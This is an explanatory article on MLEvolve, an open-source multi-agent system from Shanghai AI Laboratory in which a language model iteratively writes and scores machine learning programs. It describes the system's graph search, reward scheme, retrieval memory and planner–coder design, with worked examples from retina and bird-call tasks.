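# MLEvolve, Shanghai AI Laboratory's autonomous machine learning engineering system

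## What is MLEvolve, and where did it come from?

MLEvolve is an open-source system in which a large language model writes, runs, scores and rewrites complete machine learning programs. It comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also publishes the Intern family of open models, and from East China Normal University. Du, Yan and colleagues (2026) described the design in *MLEvolve* and tested it mainly on past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. The system reached a medal-winning score in 65.3% of those contests.

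MLEvolve automates machine learning engineering (MLE), which means building a working predictive model for a given task, from data preparation through training to final predictions. People do this largely by trial and error. They write a program, look at its score, change something and run it again.

### From a task description to a file of predictions

One of the test tasks is a 2019 Kaggle competition on eye disease in diabetics. Competitors received photographs of retinas that clinicians had graded for severity and had to predict the grades for a second, ungraded set. MLEvolve starts from the same material, a written task description and a folder of data. According to *MLEvolve* (2026), the README file that accompanies the code, each run produces a folder with the best program, several candidate files of predictions and a log of the search.

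MLEvolve works in a loop, which the project's web page, InternScience's *MLEvolve*, divides into planning, building, evaluating and evolving. (InternScience is the name under which the group publishes its code.) The language model first drafts a few complete programs, three by default. The software around it runs each one and reads the score from the output. If a program crashes, the model gets the error message and tries to fix it; otherwise, it proposes a change that might raise the score. The loop continues for at most 500 steps or 12 hours.

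Du and colleagues reproduce part of a run on the retina task. In one line of attempts, the first draft evened out the photographs' colors, cropped their empty borders and trained a classifier on top of DINOv3, a ready-made image model. After six steps that line had stopped improving, and the next version added a second image network of a different type.

The scores in this loop depend on how practitioners divide their data. A predictive model learns from training data, which are examples with known answers. The engineer holds back some of the examples as validation data and uses them to compare versions of the model. Test data are used for the final grade, and nobody building the model sees their answers. In an MLEvolve run, the candidate programs print their scores on validation data, and the search uses those scores. The graders compare the predictions with the hidden test answers only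 after the run ends. The validation and test scores can differ because, when a search tries hundreds of programs against the validation data, some will score well partly by luck.

### Models, agents and frameworks

The word "model" has two meanings here. A run trains predictive models, such as the retina classifier, on the task's data. The language model is a much larger program that its maker has already trained on huge amounts of text, and it returns text or computer code in answer to a request. MLEvolve uses it without retraining it. The main experiments used a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but since March 2026 users have also been able to connect GPT, Qwen, DeepSeek and others.

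A language model cannot run code by itself. It becomes an agent when software runs what it writes and feeds back the results, so that the next step can depend on them. That software is called the agent framework (some papers say scaffold or harness), and the language model inside it is the backbone model. *When Agents Train Algorithms*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a simple example in which the framework prompts the model for code, runs it, prompts for evaluation code, runs that, and repeats the process with the output until the problem is solved.

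MLEvolve is a framework of this kind with more elaborate rules for choosing what to try next. It is called "multi-agent" because nine agents with different instructions share the work. One drafts programs, for instance, another repairs crashes, and another checks whether information from the evaluation data has leaked into training. All nine run on the same backbone model.

### How automation spread from single stages to whole programs

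Attempts to automate this work are older than language models. With AutoML (automated machine learning) tools, a person usually lists the permitted algorithms and the permitted range for each setting, and an optimizer tries combinations. That suits a stage whose options someone can list in advance, such as picking a classifier or tuning how fast it learns. Some tools chain several such stages together, but they still use only parts that a programmer has prepared. They wouldn't crop the empty borders of retina photographs, for example, unless someone had included that step. Du and colleagues credit AutoML with real progress on data processing and model selection, but say that it often falls short of covering the whole pipeline.

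Because language models can write code, a candidate can now be any program rather than a choice from a fixed menu. The task becomes a search in which an agent keeps a collection of programs, scores them, picks one to modify, and repeats. *stratum* (Phani, Strauss and Schelter, 2026), a paper on computing infrastructure for such agents, describes them as generating and running vast numbers of Python programs, guided by performance on held-out data. Agents differ mostly in how they pick the next program to modify and in what the language model reads when it modifies it.

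AIDE, from the company Weco, was the early reference point. Weco's *AIDE ML* describes it as a tree-search agent that drafts, debugs and benchmarks code to maximize or minimize a chosen metric. Du and colleagues call its search greedy. Both descriptions can be true, because a program can store its attempts as a tree and still keep returning to the best one so far. Greedy search is simple and often quick, but it gets stuck. If the best early program for the retina task uses a small image network, a greedy search will spend hours tuning that network's settings and never return to a larger network whose first version scored slightly worse.

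In October 2024, OpenAI released MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 past Kaggle competitions with their original human leaderboards. OpenAI reported in *MLE-bench* (2024) that the AIDE framework with the o1-preview model performed best of the setups it tried. Du and colleagues list a medal rate of 17.1% for that combination in their comparison.

ML-Master, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, followed in June 2025 and replaced the greedy rule with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method that balances trying promising options against trying little-explored ones. The larger network would now get another try despite its weaker first version, because the search has hardly explored it. *AutoMLGen* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the paper on MLEvolve's direct predecessor, describes ML-Master as standard MCTS combined with a memory of selected earlier steps. ML-Master reached a medal rate of 29.3% in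 half of AIDE's running time. It also ran on a different backbone model, DeepSeek-R1, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the better search.

### What the authors set out to fix

Du and colleagues open their 2026 paper with three complaints about the agents that came before.

The first limitation is that branches are isolated from one another. In a tree search, each first draft starts a branch, and every later program in that branch descends from it. A program normally draws only on its own ancestors, so if one branch finds a good way to handle rare cases, other branches have to rediscover it or do without. The MLEvolve paper adds that most of these searches keep the same balance between exploring and refining throughout, which wastes time when time is short.

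The next complaint is poor reuse of experience. After each attempt, a typical tree search passes a numerical reward back up the tree. The reward steers the search toward better regions but doesn't record why the attempt succeeded or failed, so an agent can retry a technique that failed an hour earlier under nearly the same conditions. The MLEvolve paper's term, "memoryless", is too strong for the field as of 2026, as the paper concedes. AutoMind draws on a prepared knowledge base, and ML-Master 2.0, the successor to ML-Master, distills lessons from one task for use in another. The paper's narrower objection is that such systems either need extra calls to a language model or supply only fixed knowledge.

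The last complaint is that many agents have the language model plan a change and write the entire new program in a single answer. Even a small change, such as a different learning rate, then means rewriting several hundred lines, any of which may be altered by accident. If the score drops, it is hard to tell whether the idea or the rewriting caused it.

### From InternAgent to MLEvolve

The group's larger project is InternAgent, a system meant to carry scientific work from hypothesis to verification, which first appeared in May 2025 under the name NovelSeek. According to its 2025 README (Alpha-Innovator's *InternAgent*), the project announced on September 12 that its coding agent, InternAgent-MLE, led MLE-bench with a medal rate of 36.44%. The AutoMLGen paper, published in October, reports a rate of 36.4% and links to the InternAgent code, so AutoMLGen and InternAgent-MLE are very probably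 the same system.

AutoMLGen already had the main idea behind MLEvolve's design. It kept the tree but added links across it, so that a new program could borrow from other branches or from further back in its own. In *AutoMLGen*, Du and colleagues criticized isolated branches in much the same terms as they did eight months later in the MLEvolve paper. They also complained that agents relied too heavily on the language model's own knowledge, so they added a prepared knowledge base covering models, data handling and competition tricks.

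MLEvolve narrows that prepared material to a list of suitable models. It mainly adds a timed shift from exploring to refining, a searchable record of what the run has already tried, and the separation of planning from coding. Six of AutoMLGen's nine authors are among the fourteen on the MLEvolve paper. In the README, MLEvolve's developers thank the AIDE and ML-Master teams for their work on tree search, and InternAgent 1.5, the February 2026 version of the larger system, for the memory mechanism.

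The group released MLEvolve's code on February 14, 2026, nearly four months before the paper. On the same day it announced first place on MLE-bench, with a medal rate of 61.33%. That claim depends on its qualifier, "12-hour budget", because OpenAI's leaderboard, *mle bench*, lists two slightly earlier entries with higher rates. Disarray reached 77.78% and LoongFlow 62.66%, both with 24 hours per task. The ranking in InternScience's *MLEvolve* (2026), the README from that spring, puts MLEvolve first and leaves out both entries.

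MLEvolve is also part of the larger InternAgent project. InternScience's *InternAgent-1.5* describes it as the core of the subsystem that optimizes solutions to algorithm design problems, and invites anyone to submit such a problem through the project's public code page. Other parts of InternAgent handle the rest of the research process, and MLEvolve takes over when there is a program to write and a metric to improve.

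The team announced the higher medal rate on the project's timeline on June 1, and the paper followed within the week. The backbone model had changed from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the four-point gain since February does not reflect changes to the framework alone. Du and colleagues also compare Gemini 3.1 Pro in the paper with three other backbone models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, on eight of the benchmark's tasks. Each of the four models had or tied for the best score on at least one task.

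### How others described it in June 2026

No established news organization seems to have reported on the paper. The notices that did appear were short and give conflicting accounts of what kind of thing MLEvolve is.

The most enthusiastic coverage was a blog item, Clauday's *MLEvolve Beats AlphaEvolve at Its Own Game*. The title refers to the system's results on mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's agent for discovering algorithms. Clauday placed MLEvolve in the "recursive-self-improvement thread", meaning AI that designs better AI. That is a stretch, because MLEvolve builds predictive models for contests and does not change its own language model. Clauday also reported that the paper had been accepted at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, but the project's README from that month cites it only as a preprint.

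MLEvolve has one pool of programs and scores each program using the task's data. It is therefore not coevolutionary in the usual computer science sense, which involves two or more populations of candidates whose scores depend on one another. Latent Space's *MLEvolve* (2026), an entry in a news digest, nevertheless credited the system with a "novel co-evolutionary approach".

Scripps AI Enablement's catalogue entry, *MLEvolve*, was the most careful of the three. It summarized the design accurately and rated the system "semi-autonomous" because people define the task, the search space and the means of evaluation. *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents*, a follow-up work at ICML 2026 that uses MLEvolve as its base, describes a run without "human intervention". The descriptions differ because Scripps AI Enablement includes the setup, while the follow-up covers only what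 happens after someone starts the program.

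## How does it search for a better program?

Du and colleagues call MLEvolve's search method Progressive Monte Carlo graph search (Progressive MCGS). It adds two features to Monte Carlo tree search. The language model can consult programs from elsewhere in the search while it writes a new one, and the search shifts on a schedule from exploring to refining as the 12 hours run down.

This kind of search is best known from board games. In chess, each node is a position and each link is a move, and a computer can examine thousands of positions before it plays. In MLEvolve, each node is a complete machine learning program with its plan and score. The search has a few hundred results to go on at best, because MLEvolve must run each program to find out how well it performs, which usually means training a predictive model. The settings allow 500 steps in 12 hours, with three programs running at once.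 Using all 500 steps would leave a little over four minutes per program, so a task that calls for large image networks will probably reach the time limit well before the step limit.

### Parent links and reference links

The search starts from an empty root, with the three first drafts directly below it. When the language model rewrites a program, the new version becomes a child of the old one, linked to it by what Du and colleagues call a primary edge. Every program has exactly one parent, so the primary edges form a tree. The search moves down the tree to choose a program to work on, then passes credit for the result back up the tree.

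A reference edge records that the language model also read another program while writing the new one. Suppose the model is about to rewrite a program in branch 2, and the framework adds a strong program from branch 1 to the prompt. The new version is a child of the branch 2 program, with a reference edge from the branch 1 program. If the new version scores well, only branch 2 gets credit.

Du and colleagues ignore reference edges when crediting results, because reading a program is different from descending from it. This keeps the records simple, since each result counts once for each ancestor and for no other program. But a branch gets no credit for ideas that help other branches. If three other branches improve after the model reads a program in branch 1, branch 1's record doesn't change.

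### Choosing a program to work on

One cycle has four steps. The search selects an existing program, the language model writes a new version of it, the framework runs that version, and the result goes into the records. These steps are traditionally called selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation.

Selection begins at the root and moves down one level at a time. At each level the search computes a number for every child and moves to the child with the highest. The formula is a standard one called UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees":

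UCT = Q + c × √( ln(N + 1) / n )

Q is the child's average reward so far, n is the number of visits to the child, and N is the number of visits to its parent. A visit is any cycle whose new program was added at that point in the tree or below it. MLEvolve also adds a tiny constant to n to avoid dividing by zero. The Q term favors children with high average rewards. The square root is a bonus for less-visited children, which shrinks as a child is visited and slowly grows as its siblings are visited. The exploration constant, c, sets how much that bonus counts.

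Take a parent with 20 visits, divided among three children:

| Child | Visits | Total reward | Average reward (Q) | UCT with c = √2 | UCT with c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 1.2 | 1.98 | 1.48 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 2.23 | 1.44 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.51 | 0.86 |

Child A has the best average, but with c at √2 the search picks B, because B has had fewer than half as many chances and its average isn't far behind. With c at 0.5, the bonus is too small to close the gap, so the search picks A. It picks C at neither value. The choice switches from B to A when c drops below about 0.62.

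MLEvolve uses both of these values in the same run. The constant starts at √2, begins to fall 30% of the way through the run, and reaches 0.5 at 70%. If it falls in a straight line, the search would switch from B to A a little under eight hours in, given the same three children. In AutoMLGen, the predecessor system, Du and colleagues kept the constant at 1.414 throughout. In LLM4AD's *MCTS-AHD*, a tree search in which a language model designs problem-solving rules, the exploration constant also depends on the remaining budget.

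When the language model rewrites the chosen program, it draws on the run's memory and often edits only part of the code.

### What counts as a good result

The new program's validation score does not go up the tree directly. MLEvolve first converts it into one of three rewards:

- −1 if the program fails or produces no valid score
- 1 if it runs but does not beat the best score in its branch
- 2 if it sets a new best for its branch

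MLEvolve then adds one visit to the count of every ancestor of the new program, and adds the reward to each ancestor's total. Child A's 12 points from 10 visits could have come from four new bests, five ordinary runs and one crash. Child C's 3 points from 6 visits could have come from one new best, three ordinary runs and two crashes.

With so few visits, a single result can redirect the search. Suppose c is √2 and the search has just picked B. If the new program crashes, B's average falls from 1.0 to 0.6, its UCT value drops to about 1.71, and the search picks A next. If the program runs without setting a record, B stays ahead at about 2.11 and the search picks it again. In chess, where a search may visit a position thousands of times, one evaluation rarely matters that much.

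The three-value reward lets the search use the same exploration constant across Kaggle competitions with very different metrics. Some competitions measure the share of correct answers, while others measure an error that should be as small as possible and may be in dollars. Raw scores would require a different constant for each task, whereas Du and colleagues kept one set of values for all 75. LLM4AD describes another solution, which is to rescale each average reward between the lowest and highest in the tree.

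The drawback is that the reward ignores the size of an improvement. On a task where higher is better, going from 0.900 to 0.901 earns 2 points, and so does going from 0.80 to 0.90. Because each program is compared with its own branch's best, a weak branch can also earn more than a strong one. For example, a branch that rises from 0.60 to 0.65 in five small steps collects 10 points, while one that stays at 0.92 through five valid attempts collects 5. UCT then ranks the weaker branch higher, even though its best program scores far lower.

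The rule in AutoMLGen, by Du and colleagues, had a different flaw. It compared each new program with its parent and added a bonus for fixing a bug, so a program that only undid its parent's mistake counted as progress. MLEvolve avoids this by comparing each new program with the best score in its branch.

### The shift from exploring to refining

MLEvolve has a second way to choose a program, called elite-guided exploitation, which partly makes up for the crude reward. Without using the tree, the search ranks all valid programs in the run by validation score and draws one of the top three at random. Each program's chance is proportional to one divided by its rank, which works out to about 55% for the best, 27% for the second and 18% for the third. Even if a weak branch keeps improving, this rule can't choose one of its programs until that program is among the top three in the whole run.

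How often the search uses each method depends on how much of the run has passed. For the first half, the weight on UCT is 1.0, so every choice goes through the tree. The weight then falls to 0.2 by 70% of the way through, which is 8 hours 24 minutes into a 12-hour run, and stays there. After that, four choices in five come from the top three programs, and the best program gets about 44% of all choices through that rule alone. UCT makes the remaining fifth of the choices, so a less promising branch can still be chosen occasionally.

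The timetable accounts for how much time a new draft has left to improve. In the retina task, an unusual draft written at hour two may start badly and still have time to overtake the leading programs. At hour eleven, it would have only one hour to match many hours of tuning, so improving a program that already performs well is the safer use of the time.

The rule has some risks. The top three programs may be close relatives, such as a program, its child and its grandchild, because the formula doesn't require them to come from different branches. The ranking also uses validation scores, so if a program ranks first partly by luck, the search will devote much of the last few hours to its descendants.

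Du and colleagues describe the schedule as "entropy-inspired". Entropy here measures how evenly the search spreads its effort across branches. To compute it, they took a sliding window of the run and found the share p of selections that went to each branch. The entropy H is minus the sum of p × ln p over all branches, and e raised to the power H gives an "effective number" of branches. Five branches with equal shares have an effective number of 5. If one branch gets 60% of the selections and four others get 10% each, the effective number is about 3.4.

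In their measurement, MLEvolve's effective number of branches fell from 4.8 early in the search to 2.8 late in it, while plain MCTS with a fixed exploration constant stayed near 4.3. MLEvolve therefore spread its effort slightly more widely than plain MCTS at the beginning and much less widely at the end. A value of 4.8 requires at least five active branches, and the settings allow up to five drafts from scratch, so the early search was divided almost equally among its branches.

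The measurement confirms that the schedule directs effort as intended. It doesn't show whether the search settled on the right branches, because entropy would fall in the same way if the search settled on two poor ones. The search also doesn't use the entropy while it runs. Du and colleagues call the schedule adaptive, but the weight depends only on elapsed time, so the shift happens at the same hour whether or not a clear leader has emerged.

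### Four ways to write the next program

MLEvolve selects a program for the language model to rewrite, then uses one of four kinds of expansion. It chooses what other information to give the model based on how the search has been going.

In a primary expansion, the model works from the parent alone. This is the default. It covers first drafts, ordinary improvements and bug repairs.

When a branch goes three expansions without a new best result, the framework uses intra-branch evolution, which adds the program's recent ancestors to the prompt, along with what changed at each step and the result. Three failures in a row are common in this kind of work. If one attempt in four succeeds, the next three will all fail 42% of the time. Evolution is therefore likely to be a routine part of a run.

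The third kind, cross-branch reference, lets a stalled branch draw on the best programs from across the search. It becomes available later in the run, once other branches have produced strong programs. MLEvolve's published settings don't include the number of programs in the prompt for either kind. In AutoMLGen, Du and colleagues set the maximum at seven for both.

Multi-branch aggregation starts a new branch when the whole search stalls. If the best overall score has not improved for six steps, the model reads the top programs and their histories from several branches, then writes a new draft directly under the root. Six steps can pass quickly with three programs running in parallel, so even a short stall can trigger it. A cap of two such branches per run keeps the search from repeatedly starting over.

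These thresholds are fixed, whether a task trains in two minutes or an hour. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) applies a similar graph search to training small language models, but its agent sets its own threshold for when progress has stalled.

#### A second network for retina photographs

Du and colleagues use the retina run from the previous section as their example of intra-branch evolution. By the time the branch stalled, MLEvolve had tried standard remedies for a model that fits its training examples too closely, such as blending pairs of training images, but none had raised the score.

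From this history, the language model concluded that the type of network was the problem. DINOv3 is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and learns how the squares relate. The model reasoned that the squares could blur the tiny lesions that mark early eye disease. It proposed adding ResNet50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and is good at detecting fine local detail. The new program runs both networks on each photograph, joins the 2,048 numbers each produces, and passes all 4,096 to the final classifier.

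The diagnosis was a guess. A few failed remedies are weak evidence that the architecture is at fault, since the remedies may have had poor settings. But the guess is easy to test in MLEvolve, where the next step is to run the program. The history was useful because it kept the model from trying another remedy of the same kind.

#### A borrowed loss function for bird calls

The example of cross-branch reference comes from a 2013 competition on recognizing birds in sound recordings. For each recording, a program has to estimate which of 19 species are present. Most species are absent from most recordings, so the training data consist overwhelmingly of "no" answers.

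The stalled branch was using focal loss. A loss function turns a model's errors into the number that training is meant to reduce, and focal loss gives less weight to answers the model already gets right. It applies the same weighting rule to "yes" and "no" answers. If the model gives an absent species a 10% probability, that answer keeps 1/100 of its normal weight, and so does a 90% probability for a species that is present. With so many easy "no" answers, even these small weights can together outweigh the few "yes" answers.

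A strong program in another branch used asymmetric loss, which handles the two cases separately. With the settings the language model chose, the weight of the easy "no" answer falls to 1/10,000 or less, and the weight of the easy "yes" answer rises to 1/10. Absent species with a predicted probability below 5% drop out of the calculation. The model replaced the stalled program's loss function with this one and changed nothing else. Its plan listed what had to stay the same, including the network, the data split and the random seed. Any change in the score would then be mostly due to the new loss.

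An example of aggregation from the same competition complicates the picture. After a stall in the whole search, the model combined parts from at least five branches:

- an image network, EfficientNet-B1, that reads the sound as a picture of its frequencies, with a modified way of summarizing what it finds
- a filter that keeps only frequencies between 500 and 8,000 hertz, where most birdsong lies
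- focal loss
- a scheme that trains five versions of the model on different divisions of the data

Focal loss improved on an even simpler loss here, but in the other example the model removed it as the weak point. The two examples may come from different runs or different moments in one run. In either case, aggregation can only combine what its source branches contain, and the result may not include the best known version of each part.

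All three examples come from actual runs. They show how a change gets into a program, but not how often such changes help. The ablations, in which Du and colleagues switched off one mechanism at a time, are better evidence on that.

### Is it really a graph?

The name "Monte Carlo graph search" was already in use for a different method. In chess, different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and an ordinary search tree stores and evaluates that position separately each time. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (Czech, Korus and Kersting, 2020) describes a search that stores such a position once and gives it several parents.

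When a search merges different routes to the same position, it may explore the position thoroughly by one route and then reach it by another whose estimate is out of date. Czech and colleagues keep a value for the position and for each link that leads to it. When a link's value differs from the position's by more than 0.01, the search stops there and sends a correction back up the tree, which saves a neural network evaluation. They reported stronger play and 30% to 70% less memory use, depending on the position.

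The benefit of merging depends on how often the search reaches the same state twice. A more recent chess project, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), counted two positions as identical only if everything relevant to the rules matched, including castling rights and the relevant history of repeated positions. This eliminated most of the apparent matches. In searches of 10,000 steps, merging avoided fewer than 0.2% of the neural network evaluations and made the search about 8% slower. The network in that test was untrained, so the result does not directly contradict the earlier one.

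In machine learning engineering, exact matches would be rarer still. A language model will almost never arrive at the same several hundred lines by two different routes, and two programs that differ only in the learning rate can produce quite different predictive models. MLEvolve therefore merges nothing. Du and colleagues explain that their graph exists to move information between branches, not to compress the search space.

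*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), an outside study of agent frameworks that ran MLEvolve among others, points out that a program written with help from other branches still has exactly one parent. The other programs enter only as text in the prompt. The study therefore classes the structure as a tree with information flowing across its branches. That label seems more accurate than "graph" for how the software works, because deleting every reference edge from the records would leave all the visit counts and average rewards unchanged. "Graph" is still a fair description of where the ideas in a program came from.

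In the chess version, a link between branches carries a number that the search can use directly, but MLEvolve's links carry text, which helps only if the language model recognizes something useful in it and adapts it correctly. A better language model should therefore get more out of the same links.

### What the mathematics guarantees

None of these formulas guarantees that the search will find better programs than plain MCTS, or that it will find a good one at all. The UCT bonus for a neglected child keeps growing as its parent collects visits, so the search would eventually return to that child, but this can take longer than the run lasts. Suppose a child's only visit failed, giving it an average of −1, and its only sibling has a steady average of 1.2. Ignoring any attempt at repair, the search returns to the neglected child when the parent has about 34 visits if c is √2. If c is 0.5,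 its value for the last part of a run, the parent would need more than 250 million visits, and a run has at most 500 steps.

A larger obstacle is that MLEvolve can't list its options in advance. A chess program can list every legal move at each position, so a search that keeps trying them all will eventually find the best one. In MLEvolve, the children of a program are whatever the language model writes, and if the model never produces the right idea, no selection rule can choose it.

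Stronger results exist for searches that do merge states. In *Monte-Carlo Graph Search*, Leurent and Maillard (2020) proved a bound on regret, the gap in value between the chosen action and the best one. Their bound is tighter than the one for tree search when different routes lead to the same states, and equal to it when they don't. It relies on a fixed set of states and actions, so it doesn't carry over to MLEvolve.

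The case for Progressive MCGS therefore depends on experiments, and experiments on other systems give some reason for caution. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks. The simplest, Autoresearch, makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the validation score improves. It matched The AI Scientist v2, which uses a tree search, and both did much better than the other four. A greedy search can therefore do as well as a more elaborate one, despite its tendency to get stuck. The result doesn't settle how well MCTS works, though, because The AI Scientist v2's tree search always expands the most promising node and has no exploration bonus like the one in UCT.

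*Pioneer Agent* seems to reflect a similar view in practice. The system it describes used the full graph search, with branches and fusion, on only one of the eight benchmarks where it started from scratch. On the other seven, it improved a single line of attempts step by step.

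## How does it remember, plan and write code?

Once the search has picked a program to rewrite, the language model chooses a change and writes the code for it. This can happen up to 500 times in a run. The model retains nothing between requests, so the prompt has to include anything it should take into account.

MLEvolve looks up a few relevant records for each decision, a mechanism Du and colleagues call Retrospective Memory. It combines a list of suitable models, which people prepared in advance, with a record of what the current run has tried. An agent could instead include its whole history in the prompt. *MARS*, a paper by Chen, Mishra and colleagues (2026) on a competing agent from Google, describes AIDE's memory as all previous designs, scores and notes. After several hundred attempts, such a prompt would be very long and mostly irrelevant to the change at hand.

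### The prepared list

The list groups predictive models by type of task, such as image classification, language processing or predicting a number from a table, and includes short notes on how to use each one. Du and colleagues compiled it from open-source code repositories and competition sites. When a run starts, the software matches the task description against keywords and puts the relevant entries into the prompt for the first drafts. The retina task would bring up the entries for image classification. The first draft in that run describes its DINOv3 network as "prescribed", so the network may have come from the list.

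Without the list, the first drafts would depend on what the language model learned in training, which can be limited for a specialized field. The model can ignore the entries. In AutoMLGen, Du and colleagues used this kind of entry only for first drafts, so that it wouldn't restrict the later search. They set the probability of consulting the knowledge base for a first draft to 0.8, so about one in five started without it.

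### The running record

The second part, called global memory, starts empty and grows during the run. Each record contains a plan, its outcome, an analysis of the result and a feedback signal. On the project's web page, Du and colleagues describe the contents slightly differently, as the plan, the code, the metrics and a tag for success or failure. They also write there that the system stores every attempt, whereas the paper mentions only valid runs. The memory must include at least some crashes, because the debugging step looks up errors the system has already fixed.

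MLEvolve's memory design is closely related to one in InternAgent 1.5, the larger system that MLEvolve belongs to. InternScience describes the InternAgent memory as storing the method tried, the measured results and a judgment on whether they were an improvement.

Global memory supplies short notes from anywhere in the run, while the links between branches bring whole programs into the prompt. The framework can also use global memory for ordinary improvements, without waiting for progress to stall.

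### Finding the right records

To find relevant records, MLEvolve ranks them twice against a query, which is a piece of text such as a draft plan.

The keyword ranking favors records that share words with the query. It works well for exact names, such as a particular network or error code, but it can't match "uncommon birds" with "rare species", which mean much the same thing but share no words. The semantic ranking can match such phrases because it uses a small language model, BGE-base-en-v1.5, to turn each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A search library called FAISS then finds the records whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

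MLEvolve merges the two rankings with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion:

score = α × 1 / (k + keyword rank) + (1 − α) × 1 / (k + semantic rank)

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the keyword ranking. The constant k controls how much more a first-place result scores than one a few places lower.

Suppose the language model is working on the bird-call task and drafts the plan "Give rare species more weight in the loss." The memory contains three records:

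- A: "Removed rare species from the data; loss fell"
- B: "Doubled the loss weight for uncommon birds"
- C: "Repeated recordings of uncommon birds during training"

Record A shares the most words with the plan, although it describes nearly the opposite idea. B shares fewer words but is closest in meaning. C has no important words in common with the plan, but it deals with the same problem. The settings that Du and colleagues list don't include α or k, so the values here are only illustrative. With k at 60, the scores, multiplied by 1,000, are:

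| Record | Keyword rank | Semantic rank | Score with α = 0.5 | Score with α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 16.13 | 16.03 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 16.26 | 16.31 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 16.00 | 16.05 |

B comes first in both cases because it does well in both rankings, while a keyword search alone would have put A first. C overtakes A once α drops below about 0.33. The scores are close together because k is large compared with the ranks. With k at 60, first place in a ranking is worth only about 3% more than third place, whereas it would be worth twice as much as third place if k were 1.

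The formula uses ranks because the underlying scores aren't comparable. A keyword score has no fixed upper limit, whereas the usual measure of similarity between embeddings never exceeds 1. But ranks don't show how good a match is. Some record always comes first, even if nothing in the memory is relevant. MLEvolve's similarity threshold of 0.7 should help with this. It presumably applies to embedding similarity, since the fused score can't exceed 1/(k + 1), which is at most 0.5 for any k of 1 or more.

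Embeddings also mostly reflect what a text is about, so "blending images raised the score" and "blending images lowered the score" would probably get similar embeddings. The two statements support opposite decisions, and the stored outcome distinguishes them.

### How planning and debugging use the memory

When the language model plans an improvement, it first writes a rough plan in ordinary prose, without seeing any records of earlier attempts. The framework uses that plan as a query to retrieve related successes and failures, which the model then uses to turn the rough plan into a detailed one. For example, if the rough plan proposes blending training images and the records show that this failed twice, the model can drop the idea or apply it differently.

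MLEvolve drafts a rough plan before it searches its memory, so the memory is more useful for correcting ideas than for suggesting new ones. If the rough plan for the bird task is about loss functions, a record about filtering out wind noise will rank low, even if that filter produced the biggest gain of the run. The links between branches partly make up for this, because they select programs by score rather than topic.

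When debugging, MLEvolve uses the error message as a query to search for similar errors it has already resolved. Keyword matching is likely to be especially useful here, since the same fault often produces nearly the same message. The matching record shows how the earlier error was fixed.

*Rehearse* (2026) describes a more drastic use of memory, in which an agent checks past results to decide whether a modified program is worth the computing time to run at all. In MLEvolve, the records can change a plan, but the framework still runs the resulting program. If a training run takes an hour, skipping a hopeless one would save a twelfth of the time budget, but a wrong prediction would discard a good idea untested.

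### The planner and the coder

Du and colleagues divide each change between a planner, which decides what to change and why, and a coder, which decides how to implement it. The planner works with modules, which are parts of the program such as the model's design or the training procedure. It uses the results of earlier runs, the history of the branch and the retrieved records. The coder gets the plan and the existing program, and has to make the change without disturbing the parts that work.

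The plan from the retina run shows what passes between them. It names one module, the model's design, and gives the reason for adding the second image network. It then specifies which library to load the network from, the learning rate, and the required input size of the final classifier. It also lists what must stay the same, including the name of the model's class and the format of its inputs and outputs, because other parts of the program rely on them.

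A plan this detailed already specifies much of the "how", so planning and coding are less separate in practice than in the description. The coder mainly has to find the right places in the program and write correct code there. The split is still useful because a plan can cover every module a change affects. To replace the loss function in the bird-call program, the planner listed two modules, one that defines the new function and one that calls it during training. If the coder had changed only the first, the program would have crashed or kept trying to call a function that no longer existed.

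The planner's reasons are less trustworthy than its instructions. The bird-call plan justifies the new loss function with the claim that models using it "consistently outperform" the alternatives on this kind of audio task, but it includes no measurement to support this. No agent is assigned to check such claims. The run tests only whether the changed program scores better, which can happen for reasons other than the one in the plan.

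### Three ways to write the code

The coder has three modes, and the framework chooses among them according to the task and the state of the search.

In Base mode, the coder writes the whole program at once. This is the usual choice when there is no reliable program to build on, as with a first draft.

Stepwise mode also produces a complete program, but the coder writes it one module at a time, following the planner's specification. Du and colleagues use it for complex tasks with several stages, where a single answer would have to get too many things right at once. The retina draft appears to be an example, since the language model's summary describes combining "three steps into a unified Python script": preparing the photographs, building the network and training it.

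Diff mode edits a program that already runs. The coder returns edits that each pair existing lines with their replacements, and the software makes the substitution. The new loss function for bird calls took two such edits, one for each module in the plan. The rest of the program stayed unchanged, and the coder wrote much less text than a complete rewrite would have required.

A small edit can be correct in one place and break another part that depends on it. Small edits also suit a change of loss function better than a new overall design, so MLEvolve writes a complete new program when a draft combines several branches. The framework can use different modes in sequence, and the retina run seems to have used Stepwise for the first draft and Diff for later changes.

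MARS, an agent built by Chen and colleagues, divides its code further, writing separate files and testing each one before assembling the program. On the 22 easier competitions of MLE-bench, its best programs averaged about 1,104 lines in nearly seven files. Without this step, they averaged 475 lines in a single file. Removing the step also lowered the agent's success rate.

### Nine agents and one failed run

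The planner and coder are ways of working that several of MLEvolve's nine agents share. The agents themselves differ in when the framework calls on them and what it asks them to do:

| Agent | Task |
|---|---|
| Draft | Writes a first program, with help from the prepared list |
| Improve | Refines a program that runs, usually with targeted edits |
| Evolution | Uses a stalled branch's recent history to propose a change |
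| Fusion | Brings ideas from strong programs elsewhere into a stalled branch |
| Aggregation | Combines several branches into a new draft when the whole search stalls |
| Code Review | Reads new code for naming and import errors, suspicious patterns and the wrong metric |
| Data Leakage | Checks that training and evaluation data stay separate |
| Result Parse | Reads the score, the status and the main findings from a program's output |
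| Debug | Repairs a program that has crashed |

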